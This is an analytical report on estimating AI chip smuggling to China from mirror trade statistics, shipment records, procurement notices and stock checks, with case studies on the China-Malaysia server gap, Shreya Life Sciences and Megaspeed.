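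The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) traces trade economists' use of mirror statistics to the 1960s, citing a 1964 study by Jagdish Bhagwati. It notes that economists usually trust import figures more than export figures, because governments base duties and taxes on import figures and so check them more carefully. Customs services also use mirror gaps to decide which kinds of trade to inspect.

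The best-known application, Fisman and Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), looked for missing imports by comparing Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Evasion was about 3 per cent higher for each extra percentage point of Chinese tax on a product. The gap between the two records also depended on the taxes on similar products, which suggests that some importers had declared highly taxed goods as lightly taxed ones.

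The study's strength is that it tests for fraud by checking whether the gap is larger for products with higher taxes, not just whether a gap exists. Shipping delays and differences in accounting also produce gaps, but there is no obvious reason for those gaps to be larger when taxes are higher. An analyst who has only one gap, for one product between two countries, cannot make this check.

It is also common for the importing country to record goods that the exporting country does not. Carrère and Grigoriou call the extreme cases, where there is no matching export at all, "orphan imports". They correctly predicted up to 68 per cent of these cases from general facts about the two countries, such as distance, income per head, average tariffs and trade agreements. Some of the patterns suggested opportunities for evading tariffs. But such general facts can only show that orphan imports are likely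 on a given route, not whether a particular consignment was smuggled or badly coded.

### China's server imports from Malaysia

The main application of the method to AI chips is *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI. According to Juniewicz, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia across 2024 and 2025, 6.3 times the $0.6 billion of server exports to China that Malaysia recorded. The difference is $3.2 billion, and taking off 1 per cent for freight and insurance barely changes it.

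Juniewicz describes the pattern as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That wording is right, because the records cover servers, not the chips inside them. The gap is still more informative than the surge in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, because new data centres in Johor could explain the surge but not why China recorded servers coming from Malaysia.

The gap is also small enough that much of the trade could be lawful. In the first sixteen months of the period alone, Taiwan sent Malaysia about $11 billion of computers and parts. Even if the entire $3.2 billion gap were diverted servers, most of the hardware Taiwan sent must have stayed in Malaysia or gone somewhere other than China.

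### Why only China might record a smuggled server

A Malaysian export declaration that truthfully listed a server full of H100s bound for China would be written evidence of a breach of American law. American prosecutors could use it in court, and Nvidia or the server's builder might stop supplying the exporter if they learned of it. Until July 2025 the exporter had less to fear from the Malaysian authorities, because Malaysia had no specific permit requirement for such chips, though making a false customs declaration was already an offence.

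The Chinese buyer had less reason to hide the servers. Epoch AI notes that selling chips in China is legal even if they arrived in breach of American controls. China charges no tariff on servers, so the buyer would have saved no duty by hiding them. It does charge 13 per cent value-added tax at the border, but a registered business can usually reclaim this if it has the customs paperwork. Declaring the servers honestly therefore cost such a buyer little and made them easier to put on the company's books and resell.

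China later restricted imports of the H20 and H200, which gave buyers who expected Chinese officials to stop a shipment a reason to misdescribe it to them as well. A server that neither country records as a server adds nothing to the gap, so mirror statistics are likely to miss more of the trade as China discourages it more firmly.

Two recent seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport show how Malaysia's side of the record can be wrong. On 5 June 2026 customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the airport's free trade zone, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that they had been declared as "computer components". In October officers found another 30 servers, which Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million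 shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) says had been falsely declared as electric components. In both cases officials believed the goods were about to leave for another Asian country, which they did not name in October. If the October shipment had got through, Malaysia's statistics would not have shown any servers leaving, whatever the next country recorded.

### Innocent causes of the gap

**Freight and timing** are too small to explain the gap. Even if transport added an implausible 10 per cent to the value of the goods, the gap would still be $2.85 billion ($3.8 billion ÷ 1.1 − $0.6 billion). Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are recorded in different years, but over two years this affects only shipments at the start and end of the period. For timing to explain the gap, Malaysia would have had to export $3.2 billion of servers to China in the last weeks of 2023, more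 than five times what it recorded over the next two years.

A middleman's margin could explain a bit more of the gap. A Malaysian exporter might declare the price that a trading company in Singapore pays, while the Chinese importer declares the price that the trading company charges. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled hardware resells for 1.5 to 2 times its original price. Doubling Malaysia's $0.6 billion gives $1.2 billion, which leaves $2.6 billion unexplained.

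**Different product codes** could, in principle, account for the whole two-year gap between China's and Malaysia's figures. The boards that American and Taiwanese traders classified differently in July 2024 alone were worth more than that gap. A Malaysian exporter might classify a partly built server as parts, while the Chinese importer classifies it as a computer. Comparing the two countries' combined totals for servers and their parts (codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30) would show whether this had happened.

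That check cannot distinguish an honest difference over codes from a smuggler's false description, because both have the same effect on national totals. If Malaysia's exports of computer parts to China turned out to be $3.2 billion larger than China's imports of the same parts, that would offset the gap in servers but would not rule out smuggling. Fisman and Wei faced the same ambiguity when they studied taxes, and could make progress only because they had many products with different tax rates. The check could also miss a server declared as an "electronic component", which might be counted outside the three computer codes, among Malaysia's exports of ordinary chips, where a few billion dollars would be hard to notice.

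**Country of origin** is the other cause that could explain the whole gap. Chinese statistics list imports by the country that made the goods, while Malaysian statistics list exports by the destination the exporter declared. Suppose a factory in Johor builds a server and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells it to a company in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, and China records an import from Malaysia. The mirror gap is the full price of the server, even though everyone filled in the forms correctly.

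An analyst can test this by adding up Malaysia's server exports to mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. If the total comes close to $3.8 billion, Malaysia did record the apparently missing exports, but under other destinations. Here too, explaining the gap would not show that the shipments were legal. An H100 server shipped openly from Johor to Hong Kong still needs an American licence, and some of the diverted shipments that C4ADS traced went to Hong Kong.

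The origin rule also creates a difficulty for the smuggling explanation. A server built in Taiwan does not become Malaysian by passing through Malaysia. If the Chinese importer declares it correctly, China records an import from Taiwan, and the $3.8 billion doesn't include the machine. In one case, a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai. Its manufacturer, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). If Gigabyte built it in Taiwan, an accurate Chinese declaration would not have shown the stop in Malaysia.

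The $3.8 billion should therefore consist of servers that were built in Malaysia or whose importers wrongly declared Malaysia as the origin. Both are possible, since Super Micro and Wiwynn assemble servers in Johor, and an importer with Malaysian shipping papers might copy the country from them. The gap isn't an upper limit on smuggling through Malaysia, because correctly labelled servers from Taiwan or the United States would appear under those countries in China's figures.

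**Free zones and transit** can keep goods out of Malaysia's statistics, but they do not explain much of the gap by themselves. Malaysia's export figures include re-exports, so a server would not be missing merely because it was re-exported. Re-exports made up 26.4 per cent of the total in July 2025, or 37 billion ringgit, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun. If Taiwanese servers passed through a free zone lawfully, China should list them under Taiwan, so even if transit explained the missing exports, something else would have to explain why China listed the goods as Malaysian.

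**Legal hardware** is probably part of the $3.8 billion. Malaysian factories can build servers with no controlled chips for Chinese customers, and until April 2025 they could also install H20s without an American licence. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before that date, so a few billion dollars' worth of legal AI servers from Malaysia would not be surprising. Legal sales explain why China imported so much but not why Malaysia recorded so little, since an exporter with a lawful order has no reason to hide it. The origin rule or a difference in codes would have to explain the low Malaysian figure. For example, servers sold legally from Johor to China through Hong Kong would produce exactly the pattern in the data.

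The gap could also come from false invoicing, without any chips being smuggled. Chinese companies sometimes overstate the price of imports to move money out of the country, and expensive goods with no tariff are convenient for this. The Chinese figure would then be too high, rather than the Malaysian figure too low.

### What is normal for this pair of countries

The figures for all goods give some idea of how much China's and Malaysia's records ordinarily disagree. In 2022, before the surge in servers, China recorded about $110 billion of imports from Malaysia, 2.3 times the roughly $48 billion of exports to China that Malaysia recorded. Some of the gap comes from trade through Hong Kong and Singapore, and some from Iranian crude oil, which traders have sold to China in large amounts under a Malaysian label.

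If servers followed the same ratio, Malaysia's $0.6 billion of exports would correspond to about $1.4 billion of Chinese imports. The ordinary disagreement between the two countries' records would then leave $2.4 billion of the gap unexplained. The adjustment is crude because oil has little in common with servers, and the ratio for electronics may be higher or lower. Still, the two countries' figures would probably differ on this route even in ordinary trade.

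A stronger analysis would borrow Fisman and Wei's idea and look for a pattern that ordinary causes shouldn't produce. It could compare the gap for servers with the gap for laptops, which Malaysia and China also trade but which the United States does not control in the same way. If China recorded six times as many laptops from Malaysia as Malaysia recorded sending there, the gap for servers would look like a quirk of the statistics. The analysis could also use Malaysia's server exports to Japan or Germany as a comparison, because nobody needs to hide those.

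Timing would also help identify the cause of a gap. SpaceDaily reported that Malaysia's permit requirement took effect on the day the ministry announced it, so exporters could not rush shipments out beforehand. Exporters who had been declaring controlled servers accurately would then have had to apply for a permit, stop exporting them or lie. If many lied, Malaysia's recorded exports would have fallen from July 2025 while China's recorded imports held steady. A gap caused only by goods made in Johor and sold through Hong Kong would not be expected to widen that month.

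Average prices would show what kind of servers China imported. If most of them held eight modern accelerators, the import value divided by the number of machines should be near $250,000. Ordinary servers cost far less, often around $10,000. An average of $50,000 would suggest a mixture, but it could equally come from a few very expensive machines among many cheap ones, so monthly figures by Chinese province would be more useful than one national average.

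Malaysia could answer much of the question from its own records. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the country's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had since left, and whether they had left legally. This will not be easy, because Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and so has no list of licensed importers to start from. Its controls on chips leaving the country are more detailed. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that these controls apply even in free zones, and that the assessment form records the chip model, the destination and the end user. But the forms were introduced only in July 2025, after three-quarters of the period had passed.

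Smuggling probably caused part of the gap. Exporters had a strong motive to hide controlled servers, Malaysian officials have since caught people apparently doing so, and the gap is much larger than the usual difference between the two countries' records. How much of the gap is due to smuggling is far less certain. Until somebody adds up the trade recorded under neighbouring codes and the exports to Hong Kong, the $3.2 billion is better read as the value of trade that needs explaining than as an estimate of smuggling.

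### From dollars to chips

Converting the gap into chips requires a price, a mix of models and a guess about how much of the hardware was legal:

Accelerators = G × (1 − s) ÷ p

H100e = accelerators × c

G is the gap in dollars, s is the share of the gap that has an innocent explanation or consists of uncontrolled goods, p is the server price per accelerator, and c is the average computing power of those accelerators relative to an H100.

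Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case, $2.5 billion and 80,000 chips, imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consists of such servers (s = 0), it represents roughly 100,000 accelerators. Half of the chips in that case were B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so c is about 1.76 and the total is about 180,000 H100e. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

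Other prices and mixes give quite different answers. The table applies several of them to the same $3.2 billion, using Epoch AI's values and chip counts for each case.

| Assumed hardware | Price per accelerator | Accelerators | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro mix, half B200s | $31,250 | 102,000 | 180,000 |
| Super Micro mix at twice the price | $62,500 | 51,000 | 90,000 |
| Megaspeed mix, 80 per cent B200s | $34,000 | 94,000 | 209,000 |
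| H100s only | $25,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| H20s only | $12,300 | 261,000 | 39,000 |

The $31,250 in the second row is roughly what a server costs when it leaves its maker, but Chinese customs should record what the Chinese buyer paid. If that price included a smuggler's mark-up of 50 to 100 per cent, the gap represents only 51,000 to 68,000 accelerators. If an importer understated the price to reduce import tax, the count would be higher.

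The Malaysian seizures offer another check on prices. Officials valued the 72 servers found in June 2026 at $12.93 million, or about $180,000 each, and the 30 found in October at about $12.1 million, or $400,000 each. If every server held eight accelerators, which officials have not confirmed, those values come to about $22,000 and $50,000 per accelerator. Dividing the gap by these values gives 143,000 and 63,000 accelerators. Officials have not named the chips, so the difference in value could reflect newer models, a different number of chips per server or a different valuation method.

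If a large part of the gap were H20s, it would represent much less computing power, and the H20s shipped before April 2025 would not have breached American controls.

Uncertainty about the gap widens the range further. Allowing for the two countries' ordinary disagreement leaves $2.4 billion. If a quarter of that was uncontrolled hardware and buyers paid double the original price, it corresponds to about 29,000 accelerators, or 51,000 H100e. Using the full gap and the Megaspeed mix, and assuming no uncontrolled hardware, gives 209,000 H100e. The two estimates differ by a factor of four even though they use the same customs figures.

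### Screening individual declarations

With access to individual declarations, an analyst can look for suspicious ones without a partner country's figures. Customs services use such checks on many kinds of goods. The simplest is to look for outliers, declarations whose price per unit or per kilogram is far from normal for the product. Price per kilogram is a promising measure for smuggled servers. A smuggler can invent a value and a description, but weight is harder to falsify because airlines weigh cargo and charge by weight. A pallet of "computer components" that weighs as much as ten servers but has a hundredth of their declared value would stand out among other pallets of servers, but perhaps not among real components, many of which are cheap and heavy.

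False alarms are the main problem, because smuggled goods are a small share of trade. Suppose one declaration in a thousand is fraudulent, and a test catches 80 per cent of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of a million declarations, it flags 800 of the 1,000 frauds and almost 50,000 honest shipments, so fewer than one in sixty flagged shipments is fraudulent. The test may still be useful to a customs service that can open boxes, but if a journalist published the list, most of the companies accused would be honest.

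Benford's law is a check on invented numbers. In many large collections of figures, the first digit is d with a probability of:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30 per cent of figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. People who make up values tend to spread the first digits more evenly, so a trader whose declared values depart far from this pattern may be worth a closer look. The law holds best when there are many values and they range widely, from hundreds of dollars to millions. AI servers meet neither condition. An honest exporter who ships 200 identical servers one at a time, at $250,000 each, will declare 200 values that begin with 2 and fail the test.

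## Shipment records: following named companies

The declarations and shipping documents behind national statistics name the companies that trade, and for some countries anyone can buy copies. A researcher with these records can say that one firm sent a server to another on a particular day. But coverage is incomplete, especially on some of the routes that matter most for AI chips.

### Who sells the records

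Some governments release or sell customs declarations that name the traders. Others release ships' manifests, the lists of cargo that carriers compile from their bills of lading. Commercial vendors collect these records from many countries and sell access to companies, journalists and investigators.

The United States releases manifests for cargo that arrives by sea. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* lists 22 fields that the public can buy, including the shipper, the consignee (the receiver), the weight and a description of the goods, but not the value or the HS code. According to *Demand for data skyrockets amid trade turmoil* (2025), the data vendor ImportGenius uses AI to assign codes to datasets that lack them, so anyone who searches such records by code is partly relying on a vendor's guesses. An importer can also have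 its name removed for two years at a time, without showing that publication would harm it. For exports, the American rule withholds the consignee's name, which investigators of diversion need most.

Outside the United States, coverage depends on the country and sometimes on the vendor. Descartes Datamyne's *Asia & Australasia Coverage* lists declarations with company names for India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Vietnam, but only product totals for China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. ImportGenius also lists Russia, Turkey, Kazakhstan and much of Latin America. Trade Data Pro's *How can I obtain trade data for countries like China, Indonesia, Malaysia* describes China, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore as closed, but NBD Data's *How many countries or trade regions are currently covered by the website?* (2024) lists Indonesia among countries with open records.

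The table combines the four vendors' lists with the American rules, for places on the main AI chip routes.

| Place | Records that name companies |
|---|---|
| United States | Imports by sea; exports by sea, without the foreign buyer |
| India, Vietnam | Import and export declarations, from at least three vendors |
| Russia | Customs records, from at least two vendors |
| Indonesia | Vendors disagree |
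| Malaysia, Singapore | Closed, according to Trade Data Pro |
| China | Closed; product totals only |
| Taiwan, Hong Kong | Not on any of the vendors' lists of open countries |

When a country doesn't release its shipment records, Trade Data Pro recommends using its trading partner's. If Vietnam releases its export declarations, a researcher can see what Vietnamese companies sent to China even though China releases nothing. The method fails when neither country releases records. According to these lists, that is the case on both legs of a server's route from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to Hong Kong. Vietnam and India appear often in the published studies, perhaps more because their records are for sale than because smugglers prefer those routes.

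In 2022, India made it an offence to publish customs data that identifies the importer or exporter, unless a law requires publication or the company agrees. The penalty is up to six months in prison, a fine of up to 50,000 rupees, or both, according to lawx.in's *Section 135AA of The Customs Act, 1962*. Udayavani's *Finance Ministry makes unauthorised publication of export-import data compoundable offence* (2022) adds that offenders can avoid prosecution by paying 100,000 rupees. Vendors still sell Indian records, so a buyer can't assume they come from an official release.

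The source of the Malaysian records is also unclear. Malaysia is not on the list of countries that ImportGenius covers, yet The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used ImportGenius records to trace nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products to a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. ImportGenius presumably had another source, or used another country's records of the same shipments. A researcher who doesn't know which has no good way to judge what is missing.

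### Why air freight is hard to follow

According to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), aircraft carried more than two-thirds of the value of AI-related trade in 2025. These goods made up 53.5 per cent of the value of all air cargo but only 7 per cent of its volume. Inside Retail Asia's *Asia's air cargo market is no longer defined by e-commerce* (2026) reports that Taiwan's China Airlines has added freighter flights to South-East Asia to carry these goods, and that AI-related shipments bring in up to half of EVA Airways' cargo revenue.

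American manifests for this cargo are confidential. The rule on advance cargo information in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) exempts data on air, rail and truck shipments from disclosure unless the owner agrees in writing. This is partly an accident. According to *A Bipartisan Fix, 30 Years in the Making* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, Congress voted in 1996 to open aircraft manifests so that trademark owners could trace counterfeits, but a drafting error in another bill that year cancelled the change. The trade-data company Panjiva later sued for the aircraft records and lost on appeal, as Justia's *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020) describes.

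Senators tried again in April 2025 with the *Manifest Modernization Act of 2025*, which would make air, truck and rail manifests public. By August 2026 a version was in the Senate's package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to FDD. The measure would reveal part of the trade, such as servers flown from Taiwan to the United States, but not cargo flown from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong.

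Investigators of oil smuggling can often do without manifests because they can track the ships. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and a tanker usually carries one kind of cargo, so an analyst can tell roughly where the oil went from the ship's route. Aircraft broadcast their positions too, but one flight can carry boxes from hundreds of senders. In one American court case, a courier company flew Nvidia boards from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong, according to The Wire China. Flight-tracking data would have shown only an ordinary cargo service.

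The weights involved are also small. If each server costs $250,000 and weighs 130 kilograms, the servers needed to account for the whole $3.2 billion gap between China's and Malaysia's records would weigh about 1,700 tonnes without packaging. A large cargo plane carries around 100 tonnes, so they would all fit on 17 flights over two years.

### From a product name to a buyer

An investigator usually starts by searching the descriptions for product names, such as H100, A100 or HGX, or for servers that contain the chips, such as Dell's PowerEdge XE9680. Short names also bring up unrelated goods, such as Corsair's H100i computer cooler. Checking the declared price removes most of these false matches, because a cooler costs far less than a $25,000 chip.

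Bloomberg's investigation of an Indian drug company illustrates the steps that follow. *How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024; republished by The Edge Malaysia, 2024) draws on records from ImportGenius and NBD. It reports that Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024, for $300 million. The records gave specifications for 998 of the servers, and all of those had H100s. Each server holds eight accelerators, so those 998 alone would have contained almost 8,000 chips. The average price was $260,000, about what such a server costs, so the descriptions were probably accurate.

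The reporters then identified the buyers as two Russian trading firms, I.S. and Main Chain. Main Chain had existed only since January 2023, and its director had previously run a tourism agency and a tour operator, both since liquidated. Indian company records showed that Shreya had long depended on loans from Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under international sanctions. A second exporter, Hayers Infotech, shared Shreya's Mumbai address, and its nameplate was on the top floor of Shreya's offices. Together, Shreya and Hayers had sent Russia $434 million of technology since February 2022.

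The reporters then looked for the same servers entering India. Indian records from March to August 2024 listed 1,407 XE9680s arriving from Malaysia, sold by a Dell subsidiary in Singapore to one in India. Documents for at least 834 of the servers sent to Russia listed Malaysia as the country of origin. Dell said that it had stopped selling to Russia in February 2022 and that it required its distributors to follow export controls.

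The model, dates and origin all match. But the records match batches of the same product, not individual machines, and India imported 296 more servers than Shreya exported. The trade data also can't show how the servers got from Dell's subsidiary to Shreya, because a sale inside India creates no customs record. That missing step matters most for deciding who was responsible. Shreya broke no Indian law by selling to Russia, since India has not joined the Western sanctions.

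### Shipments to China

The studies of routes to China use the same method but have found much less trade. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were worth about $268,000 on average, roughly the price of one server with eight accelerators. In five months, Shreya alone exported goods worth more than 20 times as much as all 50 combined.

In May 2025 the research group All Eyes on Wagner, also known as INPACT, published a smaller study that gives more detail about its methods. It found six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. On the Vietnamese route, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent batches of 8 and 16 A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong in July and October 2024. The researchers used Hong Kong's company register and a press article to link Elb to Suzhou Etron Technologies, an electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai.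 A trade association's page connected Etron Vietnam to a website almost identical to Suzhou Etron's.

That is fairly good evidence of common ownership, although a shareholder register would be better. The researchers didn't need to show that the chips went on to Suzhou, because the United States requires a licence to ship them to Hong Kong too.

The Malaysian route was harder to trace. In February and March 2025, a logistics company, United Despatch Agent, sent two consignments to Chengdu on Malaysia Airlines flights. One was labelled "A100 GPU baseboard" and the other "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". United Despatch Agent appears to have been only the freight forwarder, and the supplier's name was not in the records. The only information the researchers found about the buyer, Chengdu Huo Feng Technology, was an address in the city's high-tech zone.

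They also found that several Malaysian companies had imported A100s in 2024 from a firm in Mumbai, and that Indian importers had bought theirs from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan. The boards sent to Chengdu could have followed that path, but nothing in the records connects them to those earlier sales. All Eyes on Wagner also suggests that a Huawei computing centre in Chengdu could have benefited, but the evidence is little more than that the centre and the buyer are in the same city.

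C4ADS had earlier found a similar pattern in Vietnam while helping The New York Times with an article published in August 2024. It identified a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. Trade records indicated that the company had sent similar hardware to a consignee in Beijing. The researchers were again matching types of goods rather than individual machines, so the hardware sent to Beijing may not have been the servers imported from Taiwan.

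### Procurement notices as a cross-check

Shipment records often end with a trading company or a forwarder, but Chinese universities and government bodies publish many of their tenders and contracts, which can list the product, price, supplier and the institution that wanted it. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 of these documents for The New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the October 2022 controls. Some were on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods.

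Later searches have found more buyers. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, and described a network of 374 companies, including military units, defence universities and shell companies. In November 2026, CNN counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Two with military ties had bought them within the previous few months.

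C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In those months, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. The sellers were often regional resellers with no known authorisation from Nvidia. C4ADS argues that buyers often hide the chips inside large orders covering many products. Some may, but a hospital that wants a complete computing system would normally order all of it under one contract.

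Two of the study's four examples do not name a restricted accelerator. In those, Peking University's medical school bought networking equipment, storage and a Huawei server, and Minzu University bought a facial recognition server. In the other two, a state research institute bought four A100s, and Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract.

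A notice also doesn't show when or how the chips entered China. Nvidia could sell the A100 there freely until 2022 and the A800 until late 2023, so a reseller could have supplied either from old stock. Such a sale would not be evidence of recent smuggling, though the United States may still want to keep the chips from that buyer.

Purchase records for newer chips may not show whether the chips were smuggled. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close military ties, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). H200s could not legally go to China before 2026, so a purchase in 2025 would have pointed to smuggling. By October 2026, the chips could have entered under a licence for an approved customer and then been resold inside China.

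A notice and a shipment record are most convincing when they name the same companies. C4ADS presents the university purchases and the South-East Asian shipments as two separate pathways. Without serial numbers, nobody can tell whether a chip that arrived in Hong Kong from Vietnam later reached a university laboratory.

Shipment records can also be compared with sellers' advertisements. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, describes Runli Tech, a reseller in Foshan that advertised on the messaging service Telegram. In October, the company offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300, a chip barred from both China and Russia. It said the servers were in Malaysia and that it planned to send them to Russia through Hong Kong. Trade records from the website 52WMB showed that Runli Tech had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within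 the past three years. This makes the offer more believable, but it isn't evidence that the 80 servers moved, or even that Runli Tech had them.

### Errors in the records

A search for product names finds only shipments whose records include those names. A search for "Nvidia" or "H100" would have missed the servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport. C4ADS acknowledges that it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

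Strange wording is harder to interpret. "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100" describes a product that doesn't exist, because GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand and the H100 is a data-centre chip. A clerk may have thought that all Nvidia graphics products were called GeForce, which seems at least as likely as the attempt at disguise that All Eyes on Wagner considers possible. A smuggler hiding an H100 would have done better to leave out the name.

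The meaning of "baseboard" has a bigger effect on chip counts. All Eyes on Wagner takes it to mean a single A100 card, but according to The Wire China, a baseboard can connect up to eight, so one line in a customs record could mean one chip or as many as eight. The declared value usually shows which, unless the sender understated it.

Duplicate records can inflate a total. A forwarder often combines several customers' goods into one consignment. The carrier issues a master bill for the whole consignment, and the forwarder issues a "house" bill to each customer. If a database includes both bills, the same server appears twice, once under the forwarder's name and once under the real sender's. Vendors can delete entries with the same date, weight and value, but this also removes a real shipment if an exporter sends two identical servers separately on the same day. Typing errors matter most when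 there are few records. An extra zero on one $268,000 shipment would add $2.4 million, or 18 per cent, to C4ADS's total.

Researchers can also link the wrong companies. Firms whose names differ in Chinese characters can have the same name in Latin letters, and hundreds of Hong Kong companies may share the address of one company-formation agent. A shared address is much stronger evidence when the second firm's nameplate is on the first firm's floor, as in Mumbai. A link that was once correct can also be out of date if the owners have since sold the business.

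### Why the totals are so small

Other methods suggest that smuggling is worth billions of dollars. At the prices and mix of chips in the Super Micro case, the median estimate by Epoch AI, 660,000 H100e through 2025, would correspond to about $12 billion of servers. The shipments that C4ADS found are worth about a thousandth of that. The estimates are not necessarily in conflict, because a shipment has to meet several conditions before a researcher can find it:

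V = T × a × b × c

T is the total value of diverted goods, and V is the value that researchers find. The share of T that crosses a border with available records is a. The share of those goods whose descriptions name the chip or server is b, and the share of those that researchers can link to a Chinese buyer is c.

Suppose a quarter of the goods cross such a border, one declaration in twenty names the product, and researchers can identify a third of the buyers. They would find about 0.4 per cent of the total, and $13.4 million of known shipments would imply $3.2 billion of diversion. If each share were a half, they would find 12.5 per cent, and the same shipments would imply $107 million. Nobody has measured these shares, so scaling up the known shipments gives no useful estimate of the total.

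The larger finds suggest that when shipment records miss diverted servers, concealment and unpublished records are more to blame than any general weakness in the method. ImportGenius sells records from both India and Russia, and Shreya, whose exports were legal in India, described its servers accurately. Megaspeed's purchases, worth billions of dollars, appear in the records because importing Nvidia hardware into Malaysia was lawful and the company had little reason to hide it. A diverted server is most likely to disappear from the records on its final journey to China, when the sender has the most reason to lie and neither Malaysia nor China publishes the declaration.

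A low count is therefore weak evidence that little smuggling takes place. The largest shipments may also be the hardest to find, because someone moving $100 million of servers can afford careful paperwork and shell companies. Small traders who write "A100" on the form may not be representative of the rest of the trade.

A record of a named shipment can rule out innocent explanations that a trade total leaves open. Neither new data centres in Johor nor differences in how countries record origin can explain why a Vietnamese company sent 16 A100s to Hong Kong. If the record is accurate, someone moved controlled chips to a place that requires a licence, and the shipment was legal only if the sender had one. BIS does not normally publish individual licences, so an outside researcher can't completely rule out that the sender was licensed.

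A record that names companies also gives officials a starting point for an investigation. Indian officials had looked into companies that Washington flagged for supplying Russia, but Shreya was not on that list, according to people Lin and colleagues interviewed. Once the trade records identified the company and the server model, investigators could ask Dell for the serial numbers of the 1,407 servers it had shipped to India, and ask each buyer where the machines were.

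## Imports compared with installed chips and company accounts

A stock check compares the number of chips a company imported with the number it can show it still has. The largest public example concerns Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, and leaves about 50,000 chips unexplained.

### How a stock check works

The sum is simple:

Chips unaccounted for = chips imported − chips found installed − recorded resales

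Import figures, counts of installed chips and company accounts must all cover the same companies up to the same date. The comparison must also include chips in warehouses, or they will appear to be missing.

| Term | What it needs | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chips imported | Customs records for every subsidiary and country, with the model and number of chips in each machine | The analyst misses a subsidiary, counts a shipment twice or takes an eight-chip server for one chip |
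| Chips found installed | A physical count at every site, preferably by serial number | The inspector misses a site, counts another company's machines or sees chips that leave soon afterwards |
| Recorded resales | Invoices, and export records for chips that left the country | Sales inside a country create no customs record, and a seller can invent a buyer |

Counting servers also doesn't show whether the accelerators are still inside them. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes smuggling schemes in which companies removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection. A later count of the servers alone would not detect the removal.

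### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and split from it in 2023. Within three years it was the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that by November Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs. The figure came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the vendor Big Trade Data, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's article.

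The count of installed chips comes from Nvidia staff, who visited Megaspeed's data centres and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to a Bloomberg passage that Epoch AI quotes. With no resales on record, that leaves about 50,000 of the 136,000 imported GPUs unaccounted for. At the average import price of about $34,000 per GPU, they would be worth $1.7 billion.

One of Megaspeed's import records shows why counting chips takes some guesswork. On 27 June 2024 Aivres Systems, a Californian company, sent $25.4 million of servers by air from Los Angeles to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The New York Times reproduced the entry, which lists Nvidia's H800 but doesn't make clear how many chips were in the shipment. If a server with eight chips cost $250,000, the shipment would have contained about 100 servers and 800 chips. The HS code was 8471.80,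 for "other units", so a search for the usual server code, 8471.50, would have missed the shipment.

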